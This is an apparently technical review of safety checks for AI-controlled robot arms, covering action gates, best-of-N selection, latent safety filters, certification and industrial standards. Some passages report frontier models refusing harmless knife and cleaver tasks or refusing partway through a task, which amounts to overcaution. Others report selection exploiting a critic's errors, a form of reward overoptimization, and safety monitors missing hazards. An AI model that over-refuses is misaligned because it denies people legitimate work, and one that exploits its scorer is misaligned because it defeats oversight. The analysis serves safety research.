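LEASH also gives its safety rules to the planner, while the planners without LEASH received none. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the gates from that of better instructions. The instructions probably matter a lot, because the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful simulated tasks, and Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused all the rest themselves.

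The gates seem less reliable with a weak planner. More than 99.9% of the actions the gates approved for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were safe, but these models rarely proposed anything dangerous. With GPT-6 Luna, 25 to 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate, depending on the decision model. Rejected actions never ran, so these tests can't show how many would have been safe.

### What LEASH costs

The safe-success rate includes refusals of harmful tasks, so it can rise even if the robot does less useful work. On tasks that don't call for refusal, Astra's safe successes fell from 141 to 136 of 189 runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 125 to 130.

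The effect is clearest in the tasks that needed a safer route. With LEASH, Astra's harmful runs fell from 20 of 63 to zero, but its safe completions rose only from 36 to 38. Unfinished runs rose from seven to 25, so LEASH mostly turned harmful runs into unfinished ones. On the memory tasks, both Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had fewer safe successes with LEASH.

A better reviewer reduced this problem. When GPT-6 Luna scored Astra's proposals instead of the decision model, Astra safely completed 55 of the 63 runs that needed a safer route, and again caused no harm. But each review took about 12 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 2 seconds for the decision model.

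With the faster reviewer, LEASH raised the average time per run for Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol from 245 to 249 seconds and accounted for less than 1% of the estimated cost. The relative delay is small because the planners took about four minutes per run. A VLA that produces a new chunk every half-second couldn't wait 1.5 seconds for each chunk to be reviewed. LEASH could review a longer VLA skill before it starts, but during the skill it checks only gripper openings and pouring. A sleeve that knocks over the glass while the arm moves would trigger neither check.

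### Is it safe to stop?

A stop can mean cutting the power, holding still or moving to a safe position first. If a gripper needs power to stay closed, cutting the power drops whatever it holds. Holding still is safer when the robot has a mug above an empty table. But if the robot is pouring from a kettle when a child reaches for the cup, holding still keeps the hot water flowing, so the robot has to tilt the kettle back before it stops.

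A hot pan is harder to deal with because the robot can't hand it to a person or put it on a plastic tray, and holding it in mid-air leaves a hazard at face height for a child. Several RoboRisk tasks include cookware that has just come off the heat. Under LEASH's rules, a lack of visible steam doesn't mean the cookware is safe, and the robot needs a stable, clear surface before it lets go. A useful stop therefore requires a suitable place to put the object down and a path to get there.

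Refusing partway through a task can create a new hazard. In one physical task, the robot had to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand. In two runs with LEASH, it lifted its arm and then refused to continue. Most physical runs of this kind began with the object already in the gripper, so such a refusal can leave a robot holding a cleaver near a person. RoboRisk counts such a run as safe but incomplete, even though someone still has to take the cleaver away.

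Zhu and colleagues also found that too much caution can prevent useful work. On the real arm, Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and Claude Opus 5.5 did not complete the cleaver task or a task that required handing a small knife to a person. When the researchers replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the models started at once. Their caution prevented injuries here, but it would make the robot useless for handing tools to a person.

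Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on the risks of both choices. Let p be the probability of harm if the robot continues, q the probability of equally serious harm if it stops, H the cost of that harm and c the cost of the delay. Stopping is better when

pH > qH + c, or p > q + c/H

Suppose the harm is 50 times as bad as the delay. If stopping carries no risk, the robot should stop whenever the probability of harm exceeds 2%. If stopping with a hot pan has a 5% chance of burning someone, the threshold rises to 7%. A heatproof board within reach might cut the risk of stopping to 1%, which would lower the threshold to 3%.

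An alarm score isn't a probability of harm, so a developer would have to estimate p and q from many runs, including runs in which the robot stopped. Stopping is usually least risky before the gripper closes. But a hazard may appear only later, as when a cat jumps into the laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell. So before the robot picks up an object, it needs to have somewhere safe to put it down.

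## Why can choosing from more candidates make a robot worse?

The arm in the V-GPS tests has time to score 100 candidates between commands. Nakamoto and colleagues tried scoring that many in simulation with Octo-small, which puts an eggplant in a basket 49% of the time on its own. They used two critics, one trained with IQL and one with Cal-QL, which lowers the scores of actions missing from the recordings.

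| Candidates | Success with the IQL critic | Success with the Cal-QL critic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 77% |
| 30 | 47% | 81% |
| 50 | 42% | 84% |
| 100 | 35% | 63% |

With IQL, the robot did worse with 30 or more candidates than with no selection at all. With Cal-QL, its performance held up until 50 candidates and then fell by 21 points. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute the decline with IQL to exploitation of the value function, meaning that selection favours actions whose scores are wrong. If each figure rests on 300 runs, as their main results for this policy do, the declines are too large to be due to chance.

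However, the decline appeared on only one of the two tasks tested. On the other task, picking up a can, the policy alone succeeded 31% of the time. With Cal-QL, the success rate was 36 to 38% at every number of candidates tested, and with IQL it varied between 30 and 37% without a clear trend.

### Why the highest score is often wrong

A critic's estimate is the true value of an action plus some error. Picking the highest estimate favours actions with high true values, but also actions that the critic greatly overestimates. The chosen action's estimate is therefore usually too high, even if the errors average out to zero over all the candidates.

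This alone wouldn't make the robot worse. If true values and errors both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, the best-scoring of 10 candidates has an estimate 2.2 above the policy's average and a true value 1.1 above it. With 100 candidates, these figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Half of the apparent gain is error, but the true value still rises with more candidates.

For extra candidates to do harm, the largest errors have to fall on bad actions. That is likely with a critic trained on stored recordings, which contain few bad actions. Suppose a policy makes three kinds of movement when it reaches for the eggplant:

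| Movement | Share of the policy's samples | True value | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the middle | 20% | −9 | −9.2 |
| Grasp near the tip | 79.5% | −12 | −11.8 |
| Twist the wrist sharply | 0.5% | −20 | −8 |

The critic is nearly right about both grasps and badly wrong about the twist, which no recording contains. If the robot always executes the candidate with the highest estimate, the averages are:

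| Candidates | Estimate for the chosen movement | Its true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −11.3 | −11.4 |
| 10 | −9.4 | −9.8 |
| 50 | −8.9 | −11.4 |
| 100 | −8.7 | −13.3 |

With 10 candidates, the robot usually finds the good grasp and rarely draws the twist. With 50, it draws the twist 22% of the time, which cancels the whole benefit, and with 100, 39% of the time. The critic's scores keep rising as candidates are added, so a developer who looked only at those scores would conclude that more candidates were better.

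Kwok and colleagues found a similar pattern with V-GPS's critic when they developed RoboMonkey. They took 1,000 moments from the Bridge V2 recordings, had OpenVLA propose up to 64 actions for each, and measured how far the selected action was from the demonstrated one. The V-GPS critic reduced this error by 6%, but the error grew again with more than eight candidates. RoboMonkey's verifier reduced it by 21% at 64 candidates.

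The comparison favours RoboMonkey, whose verifier learned to judge exactly this distance. It is also weaker evidence of exploitation than the eggplant test, because the V-GPS critic gives higher scores to actions that finish sooner. With more candidates, it may pick movements faster than the demonstrator's, which isn't necessarily a mistake.

RoboMonkey's verifier did much worse with a policy it wasn't trained on. In their later work on CoVer, Kwok and colleagues paired it with π0 and gave the robot confusingly worded instructions. Average success on four familiar tasks fell from 41.5% to 7.5%. They suggest this happened because the verifier had learned from OpenVLA's actions, which differ from π0's, and because it scored single steps, which broke up π0's action chunks. The test doesn't separate these causes. The same verifier did no harm when Zhao and colleagues paired it with π0-FAST, so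 a new policy doesn't always cause such a drop.

### How much more likely can selection make a rare action?

Selection can only execute an action that is among the candidates. This gives a limit that holds for any judge, however bad. Let A be a set of actions, such as all those that knock over the glass, and let p be the probability that one sample from the policy falls in A. If the policy draws N independent samples, the probability that all of them fall outside A is (1 − p)ᴺ. Otherwise at least one candidate is in A, and the judge might choose it. Therefore

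P(the executed action is in A) ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The two sides are equal if the judge always scores actions in A highest. If the samples aren't independent, the slightly looser limit Np still holds.

Suppose the policy proposes a harmful action once in 1,000 samples. With 50 candidates per decision, the worst possible judge would choose that action whenever it appeared. The robot would then execute it in about 4.9% of decisions, almost 50 times as often as with the policy alone. If a run has 60 decisions with the same risk at each, the robot would take the harmful action at least once in about 6% of runs with the policy alone and about 95% with the worst judge.

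Even an accurate judge can come close to this limit. In the example of the mug and the glass, an accurate task critic ranks the short path first. If 10% of the policy's samples take the short path, the robot executes it 65% of the time when choosing the best of 10 samples, and 99.5% of the time when choosing the best of 50.

The limit depends on the distribution the candidates are drawn from. RoboMonkey draws most of its candidates from a fitted Gaussian, so p is the probability of a harmful action under that Gaussian, which may be higher than under the policy. Guidance doesn't have this limit because it changes the action during generation.

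### The divergence from the original policy

Research on language models usually measures the effect of selection with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of chosen outputs and the model's own distribution. For best-of-N selection, this is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula can be derived from ranks. Let u be the share of the policy's actions that score lower than a given action. For one random sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, the probability density of u is N × uᴺ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the chosen actions, which is log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/N, which gives the formula. Ties between scores make the divergence smaller.

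The limit grows slowly, from 1.4 for 10 candidates to 2.9 for 50 and 3.6 for 100. But divergence can be low even when a rare harmful action becomes much more likely, because it averages over all actions. Suppose each candidate has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a harmful action, and a judge picks that action whenever it appears among 50 candidates and otherwise chooses at random. The harmful action becomes 49 times as likely, yet the divergence is only 0.14.

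Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to study how selection goes wrong in language models. A large reward model stood in for human judgement. Smaller reward models learned from its labels and then chose among a language model's answers. As the number of answers grew, the large model's score for the chosen answer rose at first and could later fall. The researchers described the curve with

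R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in the large model's score, d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the smaller model. The gain is greatest at d = α/(2β). Larger judges generally allowed more selection before the score suffered.

The eggplant results also rise and fall, but Cal-QL's fall is steeper than this curve would predict. Between 50 and 100 candidates, d increases only from about 1.7 to 1.9, while success drops by 21 points. This may be because a robot makes many choices in a row. Nakamoto and colleagues point out that re-ranking had been shown to work in language models on single-step problems. A bad grasp, unlike a bad answer to a standalone question, changes every situation that follows, and may lead to situations where the critic is even less accurate.

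### When there is nothing good to choose

If the policy never proposes a good action, neither a better judge nor more candidates will help. If each sample is good with probability g, at least one of N independent samples is good with probability 1 − (1 − g)ᴺ. When g is 1%, 10 candidates include a good one about 10% of the time, and 100 include one 63% of the time. The same formula gives the upper limit on the chance of harm, because extra candidates also make rare bad actions more likely to appear.

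In *DiVeR*'s tests in a simulated kitchen, π0 failed every run of a navigation task, both alone and when each of five selection methods chose from 16 candidate movements. π0 may have proposed no useful movements, although the result would be the same if all five methods chose poorly. The stronger π0.5 also failed every run alone but succeeded in 15% of runs with three of the five methods, so it must have proposed some useful movements.

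Even with a perfect judge, adding candidates improves the chosen action only slowly. In RoboMonkey's test with up to 10,000 candidates, the distance between the best candidate and the demonstrated action roughly followed a power law, which implies that it shrinks by only about 6.5% each time the number of candidates doubles.

These calculations mostly assume independent candidates, but samples from one policy tend to share mistakes. If each of ten candidates has a 30% chance of being bad, all ten are bad about six times in a million when they are independent, and 30% of the time when they are identical.

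Real policies fall somewhere in between. Suppose the policy's vision misses a transparent glass in 10% of scenes, and every candidate then hits it. In the other scenes, each candidate has an independent chance of about 22% of being bad. A single candidate is still bad 30% of the time overall. Ten candidates are all bad in just over 10% of scenes, and a thousand candidates would hardly reduce that share.

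The candidates also vary more at some moments than at others, and *DiVeR* treats the choice as most important when they vary most. To test this, the researchers saved 500 simulated situations, tried several candidates from each, and estimated how often each candidate led to success. The potential gain from choosing the best candidate tended to be larger where the policy's internal features varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.49. This correlation is moderate, so some important choices probably occur where those features vary little.

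Developers can make the candidates more varied, for example by rewording the instruction as CoVer does. In tests by Kwok and colleagues, combining rewording with repeated sampling came closer to the demonstrated action than either method did alone, but this result assumes a perfect verifier. More varied candidates include more unusual ones, which a real verifier is more likely to score wrongly. When the robot followed one random rewording without a verifier, its success at stacking blocks fell from 17% to 1%. With CoVer choosing among the rewordings and movements, success rose to 51%.

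### Training a more cautious judge

One remedy is to train the critic to be pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, as Cal-QL does. The most direct evidence for this is the eggplant test, where the robot choosing from 50 candidates succeeded twice as often with Cal-QL as with IQL. But Nakamoto and colleagues trained the Cal-QL critic for a million steps and the IQL critic for 200,000, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. Pessimism also didn't prevent the drop at 100 candidates.

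RoboMonkey tests a different change to training, comparing a verifier that learned to judge which of two actions was closer to the demonstration with one that learned to predict the distance itself. The two did about equally well in familiar settings. With unfamiliar instructions and environments, the verifier trained on comparisons had 6% lower error at 64 candidates. The test used recorded moments, so it doesn't show how many more tasks a robot would complete.

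Another remedy is to penalise unfamiliar actions at run time. *DiVeR* tests two methods that score candidates by familiarity alone. KDPE picks the candidate that lies closest to the others, and TACO favours combinations of situation and action that resemble its training data.

| Method, choosing from 16 candidates | π0, long tasks | π0, kitchen tasks | π0.5, kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 83.5% | 32.2% | 43.1% |
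| KDPE | 82.8% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
| TACO | 83.5% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| *DiVeR* | 87.5% | 38.1% | 54.7% |

KDPE and TACO neither helped nor hurt much. These results come from a paper on a rival method, and its researchers had to adapt KDPE to a different way of describing movements, so the original KDPE might do better.

The eggplant example shows why familiarity is a poor score by itself. The most typical movement is the grasp near the tip, and always choosing it gives a true value of −12, slightly worse than the −11.4 that the policy achieves alone. A rule that discarded only the rarest candidates and let the critic choose among the rest would remove the twist and keep the good grasp. But if most demonstrations had no glass in the way, the detour around the glass may also be rare, and the rule would then discard the detour too.

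### Combining several judges

If several judges make different mistakes, averaging their scores reduces the error. For M judges whose errors have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with each other, the spread of the average is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

times that of a single judge. With eight judges and no correlation, it falls to 35%. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 75%, and no number of judges can bring it below 71%. Judges that learned from the same recordings may all overrate the wrist twist, in which case averaging them doesn't help.

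Kwok and colleagues trained up to eight copies of CoVer that differed only in their random starting points. As they averaged more copies, the verifier became better at picking the demonstrated action from a pool of 64. This suggests that some errors cancel out, but getting better at picking demonstrated actions doesn't guarantee fewer failures on a robot. They used three copies on the robot to limit the extra computation.

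V-GPS already uses a small ensemble in training. Both of its critics learn with clipped double Q-learning, which trains two networks and uses the lower of their estimates to guard against overestimation. The IQL critic still did worse as the number of candidates grew, so two networks weren't enough to prevent this.

Verifiers that work in different ways might share fewer errors. In EVE, Ali and colleagues combined one verifier that chooses among the policy's movements with another that chooses from a fixed list of recovery movements. The pair gave the best results on four of six simulated tasks, and equal weights worked best on the one task where they compared weights. The gains were small, at most 2.2 points over the policy alone, and on one task the pair did slightly worse than the policy.

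### Fewer candidates and softer choices

Using fewer candidates is the simplest remedy, and it limits the damage whatever errors the judge makes. If the policy proposes a certain action once in 1,000 samples, cutting the number of candidates from 50 to five lowers the limit on how often that action can be chosen from 4.9% to 0.5%. But it also makes good options less likely to appear. If 5% of samples are good, the chance of having at least one good candidate falls from 92% to 23%.

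The best number of candidates depends on the judge. On the eggplant task, it was 10 for IQL and 50 for Cal-QL, out of the four numbers tested. With *DiVeR*'s own verifier, results were still improving at 32, the most tested. EVE draws the candidate movements on a camera image, and a vision-language model chooses among them. Five candidates worked better than three, but seven worked worse, perhaps because the model couldn't tell so many apart. EVE's entire gain on that task was less than two points over about 1,000 runs, so this pattern could easily be chance.

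A developer therefore has to find the right number of candidates by measuring the robot's success, and should do so on different tasks from those used for the final test. The critic's scores can't be used to choose the number, because they go up with more candidates even when the robot gets worse.

The robot can also choose less greedily. With the softmax rule from V-GPS, a higher score makes an action more likely but not certain. In the eggplant example, with a temperature of 1 and a very large number of candidates, the robot twists its wrist 6% of the time. The average true value is −10.3, which is better than the policy alone and doesn't get worse as the number of candidates grows further. With a temperature of 0.1, the robot twists its wrist more than 99.9% of the time, because even a modest difference in scores outweighs how rarely the policy proposes the movement.

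The experimental evidence for softer selection is weaker than this calculation might suggest, because Nakamoto and colleagues didn't report separate results for each temperature.

Ali and colleagues varied how strongly the verifiers' choice guides the policy's denoising. Success was highest at a moderate weight and dropped sharply at lower or higher weights. It also fell drastically when the verifiers' movement completely replaced the policy's. But the fixed recovery movements controlled only the robot's base and filled in arbitrary values for the arm, so the robot could fail even when the verifiers had picked a sensible movement.

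## What do these checks guarantee?

Re-ranking candidate actions does not prove that a robot will avoid harm. Choosing among fewer candidates limits how often the robot takes a rare harmful action, but that limit depends on how often the policy proposes such an action, which nobody knows in advance. To prove that a robot avoids harm, a developer needs a definition of harm, a way to predict what follows each action, and a fallback that works.

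### What an exact safety value proves

A reachability filter has all of these. If its safety value V is exact and the robot starts where V is at least 0, the robot never fails. By definition, a state where V is at least 0 isn't a failure, and some action leads from it to another such state. Whether the filter allows the policy's action or uses the fallback's, V is still at least 0 at the next step, and by the same argument at every later step.

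The argument holds for any policy, but it requires everything else to be exact. Cao and Bansal point out that classical filters rely on known dynamics and a well-specified failure set, and a latent safety filter has neither.

| What the proof assumes | What a learned filter uses | How it can fail for the mug and the glass |
|---|---|---|
| The state is known | A latent state computed from images | The camera barely shows a transparent glass |
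| The dynamics are exact | A world model | The glass is taller than those in the recordings and tips sooner |
| The failure set is exact | A classifier trained on labelled images | Nobody labelled a cracked glass as a failure |
| V and the fallback are exact | Approximations from reinforcement learning | The fallback retreats into the glass |
| The robot starts where V is at least 0 | The learned V's own estimate | The arm is already leaning on the glass |

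Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly solved latent safety value gives an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. In their simulated car test, where they could compute the correct value, the learned value classified about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. When they trained a world model on drives without right turns, the resulting filter treated states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right. The missing data made that filter too cautious, but the world model trained without examples of a car entering the forbidden area made the opposite error.

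### What the encoder leaves out

A world model can predict every camera image correctly and still fail to represent a danger that the images don't show. Suppose a closed pot stands on a hob, and the camera image looks the same whether the hob is on or off. The pot stays cold in one run and keeps getting hotter in another, but the latent states and the robot's actions are identical in both. Any program that receives only these must therefore return the same result for both runs. Checking the world model's predictions against new images doesn't reveal the danger either, because the predictions are correct.

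*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) proves by construction that this can happen. In its example system, a hidden quantity grows without limit and makes the system less and less safe, but does not show up in the latent state. No safety certificate based on the latent state exists for this system. The proof does not establish how often robots encounter such a failure.

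*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes a test in which a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With a filter that used only an ordinary camera, the arm failed in 17 of 20 trials. When the filter also used a thermal camera, the arm always lifted the pan in time. In another test, the robot tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only world model had predicted less than a 20% chance of one. A version with a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

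When the hidden quantity stays within limits, a safety margin can make up for it. Mootz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true safety h, which is negative in a failure:

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D)

Here γ is the largest error in the predicted rate of change of the latent state, L is how steeply the filter's barrier function can change with the latent state, and α is the rate from the barrier condition. D measures what the encoder leaves out, and is the most a state's true safety can fall below that of a reference state with the same latent state.

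Suppose h is the clearance between mug and glass. If L is 1, γ is 0.5 centimetres per second and α is 1 per second, the model error lowers the guaranteed clearance by 0.5 centimetres. If the encoder can't distinguish glasses whose heights differ by 2 centimetres, D is up to 2 centimetres, and the two errors together could leave the mug 2.5 centimetres too low. The developer can add a 2.5-centimetre margin to the barrier, provided the robot can still satisfy the stricter condition.

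The bound also requires that the barrier doesn't overstate the safety of the reference state. Finding D requires knowing the true state, which a camera-based robot doesn't. But D is worth estimating in a laboratory. In tests with a simulated cart that balances a pole, Mootz and colleagues found that D, unlike the model error, indicated which encoders gave a useful bound.

### Certifying a learned safety value

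Several groups have tried to certify the value function itself. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) alternates between training a network and using a solver to search for a state where the network's error exceeds a chosen limit. The solver treats the network and the equations of motion as formulas. Training continues if it finds such a state. If it shows that none exists, the error stays within the limit over the whole region, including at states that nobody sampled. The method takes a lot of computing.

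*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and Wei, 2024) also trains on the counterexamples and provides a benchmark of nine common control tasks. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) extends certification to reaching a goal safely under the worst disturbance. In the mug example, this would cover reaching the shelf as well as avoiding the glass.

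Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, replace the exhaustive search with random tests. They draw N states from the set that the network classifies as safe and simulate the learned controller from each. If none of the runs fails, and

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β

then at most a share ε of the set is unsafe, with confidence 1 − β. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% is unsafe, a developer needs 299 runs without a failure. For 0.1% and a one-in-a-million chance of being misled, the number is 13,809, which is easy in simulation but very slow on a real arm.

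A longer version of the formula allows some failures but gives a weaker bound. Lin and Bansal used it for three simulated cars that had to avoid one another, a problem with nine state variables. Lowering the guarantee from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set by about 45%.

This kind of certificate puts an upper bound on the share of states in a set that are unsafe, but a robot doesn't visit states at random. If the unsafe 0.1% are states with the mug just above the glass, a policy that tends to take the short path may enter them on every run.

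These methods also need equations of motion or a simulator that the developer trusts. They could prove that V is right for a world model, but the robot would still be exposed to that model's errors.

Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, prepare for such errors by computing the safety value under the worst plausible prediction:

V(z) = min( l(z), maxₐ min_d V(f_d(z, a)) )

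Here f_d is any version of the dynamics within a set around the world model. The guarantee would hold if the true dynamics always lay in that set and V were calculated exactly. Conformal prediction determines the size of the set so that it covers, for example, 99% of new runs on average if they resemble the recorded ones. Reinforcement learning only approximates V.

In a car simulation where outside forces pushed the car off course, 2.1% of filtered runs failed with this method, compared with 21.8% with an ordinary latent filter. On a real robot arm, the worst-case filter cut failures from 44% to 13%. These are large improvements, but a 13% failure rate is far from a guarantee. The calibration also compares the world model's prediction only with the encoder's output for the next image, so a wrong prediction about a drink's temperature doesn't count as an error if neither contains the temperature.

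### A limit that holds on average

Calibration can also limit a filter's errors directly. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests this on a simulated ball in a maze. A planner proposes five pushes at a time, and the filter either accepts them or brakes the ball. A proposal is a hazard if the ball would touch a wall or a block during the pushes or the braking that follows. The filter gets the ball's position from motion sensors, but the block appears only in the camera images.

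Conformal prediction sets the filter's threshold, using one hazard from each of 598 recorded runs. The filter has at most a 2% chance of accepting a new hazard from the same conditions. If braking always works, the ball then also has at most a 2% chance of leaving the states it can recover from in one step. In 2,500 simulated checks, braking never led to a later collision.

They compared three sources for the filter's latent state. The results for goals come from separate runs with the planner.

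| Encoder used by the filter | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| A copy also trained on safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| A separate one, trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters stayed within the 2% limit, allowing for sampling error. But the filter that used the planner's encoder accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. The limit applies to the average over all hazards, and this filter could recognise most wall hazards from the ball's position. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, it never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. The filter with the separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs. A household robot could likewise meet a 2% limit and still miss most transparent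 glasses, if they made up a small enough share of the hazards.

Mootz and colleagues also measured how many safe examples a filter must refuse because of its encoder. They grouped similar latent states and actions, then counted the safe examples that shared a group with a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse all of those examples to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. They made up about 96% of safe examples with the planner's encoder and about 45% with the separate encoder. The filters in the table refused fewer because they could make different decisions within a group and could accept 2% of hazards.

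The limit applies to each hazard separately, so if a policy proposes ten and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is up to 18%. The recordings contained random actions, whereas a planner chooses actions to reach a goal and may favour hazards that the filter misses. The researchers leave a bound for planned actions to future work.

### What is a passed check worth?

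How far a user should trust an accepted action depends on the policy as well as the verifier's error rate. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. If 20 of the policy's 100 candidates are good, the verifier accepts 19 good ones and 8 bad ones, so 70% of accepted candidates are good. If 60 are good, it accepts 57 good ones and 4 bad ones, so 93% of accepted candidates are good.

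Drawing a new candidate after each rejection makes it likely that one will pass. The table assumes ten independent tries and a robot that executes the first accepted candidate, as SEAL does.

| Share of candidates that are good | Chance that an accepted one is good | Chance that at least one of ten passes | Chance that the robot executes a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93% | Over 99.9% | 7% |
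| 20% | 70% | 96% | 28% |
| 1% | 9% | 68% | 62% |
| 0% | 0% | 65% | 65% |

The check is therefore least reliable when the policy performs worst. When every path hits the glass, the robot should stop, but this verifier lets it go ahead 65% of the time. If only 20% of candidates are good, the verifier could accept no more than about 0.24% of the bad ones, instead of 10%, for an accepted candidate to have a 99% chance of being good.

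Developers usually measure a verifier on tasks that the policy handles fairly well. If the robot moves to a new kitchen where the policy produces fewer good candidates, an accepted action is less likely to be good, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. In practice, the error rates would probably rise too.

### When two checks miss the same thing

If two checks each miss 10% of hazards independently, together they miss 1%. Now suppose both use the same camera, and half of each check's misses are hazards the camera can't show. Both checks miss that same 5%, and their combined miss rate is about 5.3%. Adding a third check with the same camera can't bring the combined rate below 5%.

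The maze test gives unusually direct evidence of a shared error, because the filters received the same images and differed mainly in their encoders. The small separate encoder retained information about the block. The planner's encoder, which had learned to predict its own next latent state, discarded that information even though the block was in the image. A copy of the planner's encoder that was also trained on safety labels did little better.

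A new encoder can recover information that another one discards, but not information missing from the image. In the wax test, for example, the robot needed a thermal camera to reliably avoid overheating.

A verifier that uses the policy's cameras, vision network or training data can make the same errors as the policy. A pressure-sensitive mat that stops the arm when someone steps on it shares almost nothing with the policy, but it can't protect the glass.

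### A verdict has to arrive in time

If the hand moves at speed v, the check and the controller take time t, and the arm slows at rate b, the hand travels

distance = v × t + v²/(2b)

before it stops. At half a metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, that is 5 + 5 = 10 centimetres. With the 7.4 seconds that GPT-6 took as a judge, the hand would travel 3.7 metres before it began to brake. Such a judge can approve a movement in advance but can't interrupt one.

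Researchers usually report the mean or median time a check takes, but a guarantee depends on the longest time. A filter that runs 15 times a second and is late once in 1,000 checks is late about once every 67 seconds. The controller therefore needs a rule for what to do when a result is late, such as slowing the robot until it arrives. Nakamura and colleagues note that developers often set a safety filter's threshold above zero, partly to allow for delays. That margin covers a typical delay but doesn't limit how long a delay can last.

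### What industry asks of a safety function

Industrial engineers have long worked with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system working correctly. They define a safety function for a specific hazard, such as "stop the arm within 0.2 seconds when someone opens the gate". They then decide how reliable that function must be and collect evidence that it meets that requirement.

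IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that a machine needs often or continuously, level 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 fewer than one per ten million. ISO 13849, which covers the control systems of machinery, uses performance levels from a to e, and level d has the same failure limit as safety integrity level 2. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, required by default performance level d and a design in which no single fault disables the safety function. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly.

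A 2% limit on accepted hazards looks weak compared with these figures. Suppose one of the 100 daily mistakes in the example from Rachman and colleagues would hurt somebody if nothing stopped it. A filter that misses 2% of hazards would let one through every 50 days, or about 0.0008 per hour, which is more than 800 times the limit for level 2. A developer would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million hours. That is around 340 years for one robot, or four months for 1,000 robots, running day and night.

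The comparison is rough, because those rates mainly describe random hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. IEC 61508 treats software errors as systematic, meaning the same conditions always produce the same error. It controls them through requirements on how people specify, write, review and test the software. A neural network that fails to detect a transparent glass also has a systematic fault, but engineers can't find it by reading the code.

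Run-time assurance avoids the need to certify a machine's most complex controller. That controller runs the machine while a monitor checks that the machine is still within limits from which it can recover. If it isn't, a switch hands control to a simple, trusted controller. The safety case then depends on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

A latent safety filter has the same structure, but its monitor and fallback are both learned. The maze test is closer to the industrial design because its fallback is a plain braking rule. AEGIS uses an explicit geometric rule, but relies on learned detectors for the shapes. A developer can build both the monitor and the fallback from conventional parts when the task is to keep an arm away from people, using a laser scanner and a brake, but nobody has an equally simple monitor for detecting that a bag of sweets is about to spill.

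### Standards for AI and NVIDIA's Halos

Standards bodies have begun to address AI directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and AI used to design safety functions. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. BSI, the British standards body, says the planned successor, TS 22440, has the same scope. On 11 April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the part of TS 22440 that contains worked examples.

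A learned filter that must stop a robot from hurting someone would count as AI inside a safety function. A laser scanner that stops a VLA-controlled arm would instead be a conventional safety function applied to an AI system, and established methods already cover most of its requirements.

European law is also changing, with the Machinery Regulation replacing the current directive from 20 January 2027. Some older summaries give 14 January, which the EU has since corrected, as a comparison by IBF Solutions shows. A Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms 20 January and describes a 2026 amendment meant to fit the AI Act's requirements into the regulation. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, lists a vision system that detects people among the devices that could otherwise fall under two regulations.

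Companies also sell hardware for this purpose. In June 2026 NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, which combines a computer for AI models with a separate safety processor. NVIDIA says this processor has its own power, clock and connections, and is "SIL 3 capable", meaning it is suitable for functions up to level 3 of IEC 61508. In one configuration, AI programs run in one virtual machine and safety-critical functions in another, under an operating system with a long record in certified products. Another part of Halos uses cameras around the workplace to adjust how the robot behaves.

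These features address some of the problems above. A fault in the AI software is less likely to stop the safety program, and wall cameras can show a person whom the robot's own camera misses. But the rating covers the hardware, and it doesn't show that a network running on that hardware finds every person or predicts every spill.

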